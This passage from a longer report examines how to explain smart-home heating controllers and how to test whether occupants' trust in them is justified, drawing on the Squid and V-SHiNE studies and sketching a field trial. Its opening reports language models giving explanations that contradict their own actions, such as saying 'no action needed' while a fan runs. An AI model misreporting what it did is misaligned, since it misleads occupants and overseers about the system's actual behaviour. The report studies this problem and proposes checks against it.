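These sentences are fluent, and an occupant who saw only "no action needed" would have no reason to suspect that the fan was running. Mistral 7B usually gave sounder reasons, but when instructed to prioritize minimal heater use, it tried to control the temperature with the fan and left the box much too cold. Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o gave reasons that matched their actions. Qwen-3 controlled the temperature best, with an average error of 0.09 °C when it could use both devices freely.

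All five models date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so crude contradictions like these should be less common in a current system. A small model on a cheap thermostat could still produce them. Consistency is only a minimum requirement. Østensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, even when the two agree. To test whether the stated reason mattered, someone can change the reading it mentions and see whether the action changes, as with the blind.

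When a language model explains a separate neural policy, it is safer to give the model only facts that have already passed the tests: the command that reached the motor, the readings that would have reversed that command, the forecast and the available options. Ordinary code can then check every number and direction in the model's text against those facts, and show the fixed template instead if anything differs. If an occupant asks "Will it do that tomorrow?", the language model should request a new run of the policy on tomorrow's forecast and report the result, because its own guess would sound just as convincing.

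## Testing whether explanations lead to justified trust

An explanation can pass every check against the controller's policy and still not help the person who reads it. An occupant may ignore an accurate message about the 15:00 heating, misread it, or start accepting everything the controller does. To find out whether explanations lead to justified trust, researchers have to compare what occupants do with and without them.

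### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Most studies measure trust by asking participants about it. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for example, participants rated the statement "I trust the autonomous system" on a seven-point scale after each scenario. Such ratings are easy to collect and useful, since people who distrust a controller may switch it off. But a higher rating is an improvement only if the trust is justified.

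The University of Cologne's *Projects and Theses* describes an experiment by Daniel Pöttgen in which 162 online participants could not tell whether the system was right because the task was too hard to judge. Those who saw misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more and agreed more often with its unreliable predictions. Heating is often similarly hard to judge, because few occupants can work out whether running the heat pump at 15:00 saved them money.

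People also misjudge their own understanding. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, cite a review of 97 user studies that found explanations make people more confident that they understand a system, while the effect on trust remains unclear. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ratings alone are therefore not enough. It adds that a test has to match the explanation's purpose, because an explanation that helps a researcher find a bug may not help an ordinary user judge how much to trust the system.

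### Forty actions, with and without explanations

Suppose a controller takes 40 noticeable actions in a month, of which 30 suit the occupant and 10 do not. The table compares a month without explanations and a similar month with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable actions accepted | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unsuitable actions accepted | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
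| All actions accepted | 87.5% | 75% |
| Correct decisions | 72.5% | 85% |

Overall acceptance fell, and someone who looked only at the override log would conclude that the explanations had damaged trust. In fact the occupant accepted just as many good actions and corrected seven bad ones instead of two. A simple score for this is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

$$R = \frac{\text{suitable actions accepted}}{\text{all suitable actions}} - \frac{\text{unsuitable actions accepted}}{\text{all unsuitable actions}}$$

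$R$ rises from 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An occupant who accepts everything or cancels everything scores 0, so a very persuasive explanation could reduce $R$ to 0 by raising acceptance to 100 per cent. The score ignores how serious a mistake is, so accepting an action that leaves the bedroom cold all night lowers it no more than accepting one that turns on a lamp unnecessarily. Researchers should therefore report expensive or uncomfortable mistakes separately.

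One month of data from one occupant is too little to show whether explanations have an effect, so a study has to combine data from many homes. If explanations had no effect, a difference as large as that between 8 out of 10 and 3 out of 10 would still arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

Researchers also have to decide which actions were unsuitable, and they cannot tell this from whether occupants accepted them. In Chiang and colleagues' mock living room, people did not generally object to actions based on a false prediction if the actions seemed reasonable or potentially useful. Researchers could ask each household in advance what it wants from the heating. Someone who does not know which homes received explanations could then judge the actions against those wishes. Some cases will remain debatable, and the judge should be able to mark them as such.

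### What else to measure

$R$ covers only actions that occupants notice and can change. Other measures fill the gaps, though each can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next action | Ask what the controller will do, then compare | Always answering "nothing" is usually right |
| Detection of faults | Introduce known faults and count reports | People who suspect everything find every fault |
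| Overrides | Log each change and the conditions at the time | Fewer may mean resignation |
| Disabled features | Log when occupants switch them off and on again | A feature left on may simply be forgotten |
| Comfort | Short surveys and room temperatures | People who are tired of surveys stop answering |
| Energy | Meter readings, adjusted for weather | A colder house uses less |

Asking people to predict what a controller will do is a good test because it doesn't require their opinion about trust. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) used this test with an agent that plays a video game. Participants watched five clips, predicted what the agent would do next in new situations, and then filled in a trust scale. In a house, the questions should be about changes that might well happen, such as the heat pump starting before 17:00 tomorrow. Asking people how sure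 they are would also show when they are confident but wrong.

The best evidence that explanations can improve both prediction and reliance in a smart home comes from a rule-based system. Coppers, Vanacken and Luyten, in *FORTNIoT* (2020), simulated how the home's if-then rules would respond to forecasts such as the time of sunset. They then showed people what the home would do later and why, for instance that a shutter would come down at sunset if anyone was in. In a comparison of 42 people with and without these predictions, those with them understood the home's future behaviour more accurately, were more confident in that understanding, and had more appropriate trust in what the home would and would not do.

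A designer could run a neural policy on tomorrow's forecast in the same way. However, Coppers and colleagues assumed that the forecasts were complete and accurate, and they describe predictions of what users will do as highly uncertain. A learning controller depends on such predictions whenever it starts heating before someone returns.

The form of an explanation can also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups, which received no explanation, scores for the importance of each input, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range. Participants estimated a value using the AI's advice and could see a score for their performance. Only the counterfactuals with a range significantly improved both understanding and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. For the blind that closed at 14:00, a range might be "any sunlight below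 400 W/m² would have left it up", which covers many more afternoons than a single value of 300 W/m². The experiment did not involve a building, so it is only a reason to try ranges.

### Squid: a two-parameter thermostat in ten homes

McAreavey and colleagues tested explanations in people's homes, using a heating application called Squid. It ran for seven weeks in early 2023 in ten households in London and south-west England, with 18 participants. Each household received a tablet and a motorised valve for one radiator.

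Squid learned how warm people wanted a room at each electricity price, using the same type of model as SmartThermo. Electricity prices changed every half hour. Until someone adjusted it, the model was

$$T = 22 - 0.245\,p$$

where $T$ is the setpoint in °C and $p$ is the price in pence per kilowatt-hour. At the trial's average price of 12.5 pence, this gives 18.9 °C, which the valve rounded to 19 °C. At the maximum of 35 pence it gives 13.4 °C, rounded to 13.5 °C.

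A manual change held for an hour and also moved the line. With $\mu$ as the pair of numbers that define the line, the update amounts to

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\Sigma x}{1/\beta + x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma x}\,\big(y - \mu^{\mathsf T}x\big)$$

Here $y$ is the temperature the person asked for, $x$ is the pair $(1, p)$, $\Sigma$ describes the model's uncertainty about the two numbers, and $\beta$ sets how much weight one request gets. Suppose the price is 20 pence, the default model sets 17 °C, and someone asks for 20 °C. With Squid's initial values of $\Sigma$ and $\beta$, the line becomes $T = 22.17 - 0.173\,p$.

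| Price per kWh | Setpoint before | Setpoint after one request for 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4p | 21.5 °C | 22 °C |
| 12.5p | 19 °C | 20 °C |
| 20p | 17 °C | 18.5 °C |
| 35p | 13.5 °C | 16 °C |

If the price has not changed, a person who asks for 20 °C gets 18.5 °C an hour later. The request also raises the temperature at other prices, which the person may not have been thinking about. Squid kept five models for different parts of the week, such as mornings and weekends, and a request changed only the model in use at the time.

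Users could inspect all of this. One page showed the price-temperature line, the "preferred temperature if energy were free" (the 22 in the formula) and a gauge for price sensitivity. Another showed upcoming prices and setpoints, and a log recorded each event in a sentence. Four interactive charts on a further screen showed the user's past requests, the model's two numbers with their uncertainty, its predictions, and the resulting schedule. Users could step back through their requests and see how the model changed. The researchers also gave each household a 30-minute training session and sent four one-minute videos, which several people did not watch.

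### How people used the explanations

After the first three weeks, participants ranked six parts of the application from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used).

| Part of Squid | Mean rank | Use after faults began |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel with temperature control | 6.00 | Still high |
| Weekly schedule | 4.08 | Lower |
| Price-temperature line and gauge | 3.15 | Higher |
| Upcoming prices and setpoints | 2.31 | Lower |
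| Event log | 2.15 | Much higher |
| Four interactive charts | 1.46 | Still low |

The most detailed explanation came last. One participant said that four graphs for a radiator were too many. Another compared Squid with a robot vacuum cleaner, where a full bin was enough to show him that it worked. A third did not want to know how the algorithm worked as long as he was comfortable.

These ranks do not measure only people's interest in explanations. The parts with controls ranked highest, while the four charts had no controls, sat behind a link and did not all fit on the tablet's screen at once. The ranks are self-reports because the log of page visits accidentally included the researchers' own.

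People nevertheless understood Squid better than its predecessor, SmartThermo. Several SmartThermo users thought that it learned temperatures for different times of day, but McAreavey and colleagues found no Squid user who misunderstood what the system learned. The two studies had different participants and the applications differed in several ways, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

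Participants understood the general principle that Squid lowered the temperature when prices rose, but showed no sign of knowing how a request changed the model. Two asked how Squid could know what temperature they would prefer if energy were free, since they had never faced that situation or chosen a setting that high. The worked example suggests why this puzzled them. A request for 20 °C raised the model's estimate of that temperature from 22.0 to 22.2 °C, because the estimate is the point where the line meets a price of zero. Many also misread the shaded bands that showed the model's uncertainty, and one person took a band to be the household's comfort zone.

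The line chart helped one couple question the model. Naadir and Wiola thought that their preferred temperature should follow a curve or stop falling at a minimum, and a straight line does neither. They may have been right to object, since the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between price and any user's requests, possibly because the prices came from 2019 and didn't affect anyone's bill. People could therefore correctly understand Squid's account of their preferences even when that account described them poorly.

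### Finding deliberately introduced faults

During the last four weeks, the researchers introduced six faults in each home to simulate tampering. Each fault made Squid choose a lower temperature than it should have. Some corrupted what Squid had learned, others corrupted the prices it received, and not all left an entry in the log. Participants knew there would be faults but not when, and they received a £10 voucher for each one they diagnosed.

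The line chart helped some people work out the cause. Simone saw that the line still sloped downwards as usual while the setpoint was very low, and concluded that the price must be wrong. Maya became suspicious when her room was set to about 15 °C. The chart showed that this was the normal setting for the current high price, so she correctly decided not to report a fault, a decision that a log of overrides would not have recorded.

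Other strategies were less reliable. Isaad only checked the log for changes that nobody in the house had made, which could reveal just one type of fault. Klara concluded that something was wrong because the gauge had moved into its red section, although Carrie's own settings often put her gauge there. Theo missed every fault that involved prices. The study reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so it shows that explanations can help with diagnosis but not how often they do.

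The faults also changed how people used the heating. The average number of setpoint changes fell from 31.3 in the first three weeks to 20.5 in the next four, or from about ten a week to five. Ernesto stopped teaching Squid his preferences because he expected to have to reset it after the next fault. On its own, the decline in setpoint changes could be mistaken for evidence that Squid had learned what people wanted.

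### What Squid implies for neural policies

A deep policy has thousands of parameters and cannot be drawn as a line on a chart. If many people ignored charts of a model with two parameters, designers should not expect them to study a chart of a network's inputs or a large surrogate tree. McAreavey and colleagues similarly argue that people who cannot understand an especially simple model are unlikely to do better with a black box, whichever method explains it. Squid's chart showed the model itself, so anyone who read the chart accurately also read the controller accurately, whereas a post hoc explanation of a neural policy can mislead even a careful reader.

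Explanations may still be useful. Squid's event log was one of its least-used parts until something seemed wrong, when it became one of the most used. People may want a reason only at such moments, as Isaad said of the log. The study also doesn't show that occupants would ignore a one-sentence explanation, like the FREEDOM texts, of an action that had just surprised them, because Squid's least popular screen explained a whole model and how it had developed.

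This sample can't be used to estimate a percentage for other households. All ten households were middle class, all but one were recruited through personal networks, and all the participants said they were confident with technology. They might have been more curious about a new device than most people. But a fault in one radiator has limited consequences, and Maya said she would have paid more attention if Squid had controlled every radiator in the home. These biases have opposite effects, and ten households are too few to tell which is larger.

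### V-SHiNE and its 159 participants

Virtual homes let researchers compare explanations across many more participants. *V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs in a web browser, where participants walk through rooms in the first person, operate devices and carry out tasks. A participant might try to switch off a heater and find that it stays on. The explanation is that the room is below 15 °C, and a follow-up question can reveal that an open window is the underlying cause.

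In V-SHiNE, researchers set up the rooms, rules and device failures in text files. They can show explanations automatically, on request or in a chat, and can connect an outside program that generates them. V-SHiNE records every interaction, the time each task takes and participants' ratings, so researchers can compare what people say about an explanation with what they do after reading it.

*Explanation strategies in smart environments* (Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 159 participants. One group received no explanations, another received fixed explanations that were the same for everyone, and the third received explanations adapted to the user and situation. Both kinds of explanation significantly improved task performance and understanding. Whether adapted explanations were better than fixed ones depended on factors such as the complexity of the task and the user's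 preferences. This is a good reason to start with a fixed template, which is cheaper to build and easier to check.

The result is stronger evidence for explanations than Squid's interviews because the experiment measured performance and included a group that received no explanations. But the home followed written rules, and nobody in it could get cold or pay a higher bill. The tasks also tested whether people could work with the system, not whether they accept its good actions and reject its bad ones. Researchers could use V-SHiNE to test this by adding unsuitable actions and calculating $R$. An outside program could also supply actions and explanations from a neural policy. Sadeghi and colleagues plan longer studies and support for several users at once, both of which matter for heating.

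### A practicable field trial

No study described here has measured whether explanations of a deep reinforcement-learning controller lead to justified trust in an occupied home. A trial could measure this without unusual equipment. *A Smart Home Testbed for Evaluating XAI with Non-experts* reports that the family of applications Squid belongs to runs on inexpensive consumer hardware. A reasonable trial would follow forty homes for a year.

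The first month is a baseline with the existing thermostat. Researchers record temperatures, energy use, overrides and comfort votes so that they can later compare each home with its own baseline. Occupants also state which temperatures they want and which they would accept to save money.

The homes then receive the learning controller and fall at random into four groups of ten:

| | Basic control | Extended control |
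|---|---|---|
| **Notice only** | Message that heating has started; one-hour override | The same message; choice of how long an override lasts and whether it trains |
| **Notice and reason** | Message with the tested reason; one-hour override | Message with the tested reason; choice of how long an override lasts and whether it trains |

The trial varies explanation and control separately because each can affect how people perceive the other. *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting* reports an online experiment with 452 people, who liked the idea of explanations but could feel less in control after receiving one. In *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents*, Doğangün explored letting people help train a system to support their sense of both understanding and control. If a trial added a reason and a better override together, researchers could not tell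 which had helped. The groups without reasons still receive a notice, because otherwise the trial could not separate the effect of a reason from the effect of getting any message at all.

The policy should stay fixed for the first comparison. If it kept learning, homes that corrected it more would soon have a different controller, and the effect of the explanations would be mixed with the effect of the extra training. Learning can start in a later stage, with the software recording which version of the policy took each action.

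The number of homes matters more than the number of actions. Suppose each home provides ten unsuitable actions, and decisions within a home have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 decisions from the 20 homes with explanations then carry as much information as

$$\frac{200}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.2} \approx 71$$

independent ones. With the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the trial could find a difference of about 23 percentage points in the acceptance of unsuitable actions. With half as many homes the difference would have to be about 33 points. Forty homes are too few to establish whether explanations work better with extended control, because measuring that with the same precision takes about four times as many.

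The trial should cover winter, summer and at least one season in between. Lowering a blind can waste energy in winter and save it in summer, so a rule that people learn from an explanation in one season may mislead them in another. A trial this long also shows whether people still read the messages once the controller is no longer new.

Researchers introduce known faults at the end of each season, after the main measurements, because such faults reduced ordinary use of the heating in Squid. The faults should be mild and reversible, such as preheating that starts an hour late, and occupants should agree to them beforehand. To count false alarms, researchers also need to ask about normal but unusual actions, like the 15 °C setting that Maya checked. They should pay everyone the same amount, because a bonus for each correct report would encourage people to search harder than they normally would.

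A trial should ask every adult in the home separately about comfort and predictions, and find a suitable way to ask older children. A household average could hide the fact that only one enthusiast can predict what the heating will do. The Open Home Foundation's *Built on evidence* describes research on homes where one person sets up the technology and another lives with it, and on the power imbalances that can result. The Squid study included at most two adults per household, and in most homes one of them did most of the work. In a flat with five residents, three did not take part.

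Finally, the trial needs a stopping rule that does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The old thermostat could take over automatically if an occupied room stays more than 2 °C outside the agreed range for an hour, or if the household reports discomfort twice in a day. Any occupant, including someone who never signed up for the controller, could also switch back at any time without giving a reason. If the automatic rule is triggered twice in a month, the home leaves the trial. Squid's researchers excluded households with anyone vulnerable to changes in room temperature, and a first trial of a neural policy should do the same, although its results would then not apply to those households. The analysis has to include homes that leave early and count each departure as a disabled feature. Otherwise the group that lost its most dissatisfied occupants would appear to have the most trusted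 controller.
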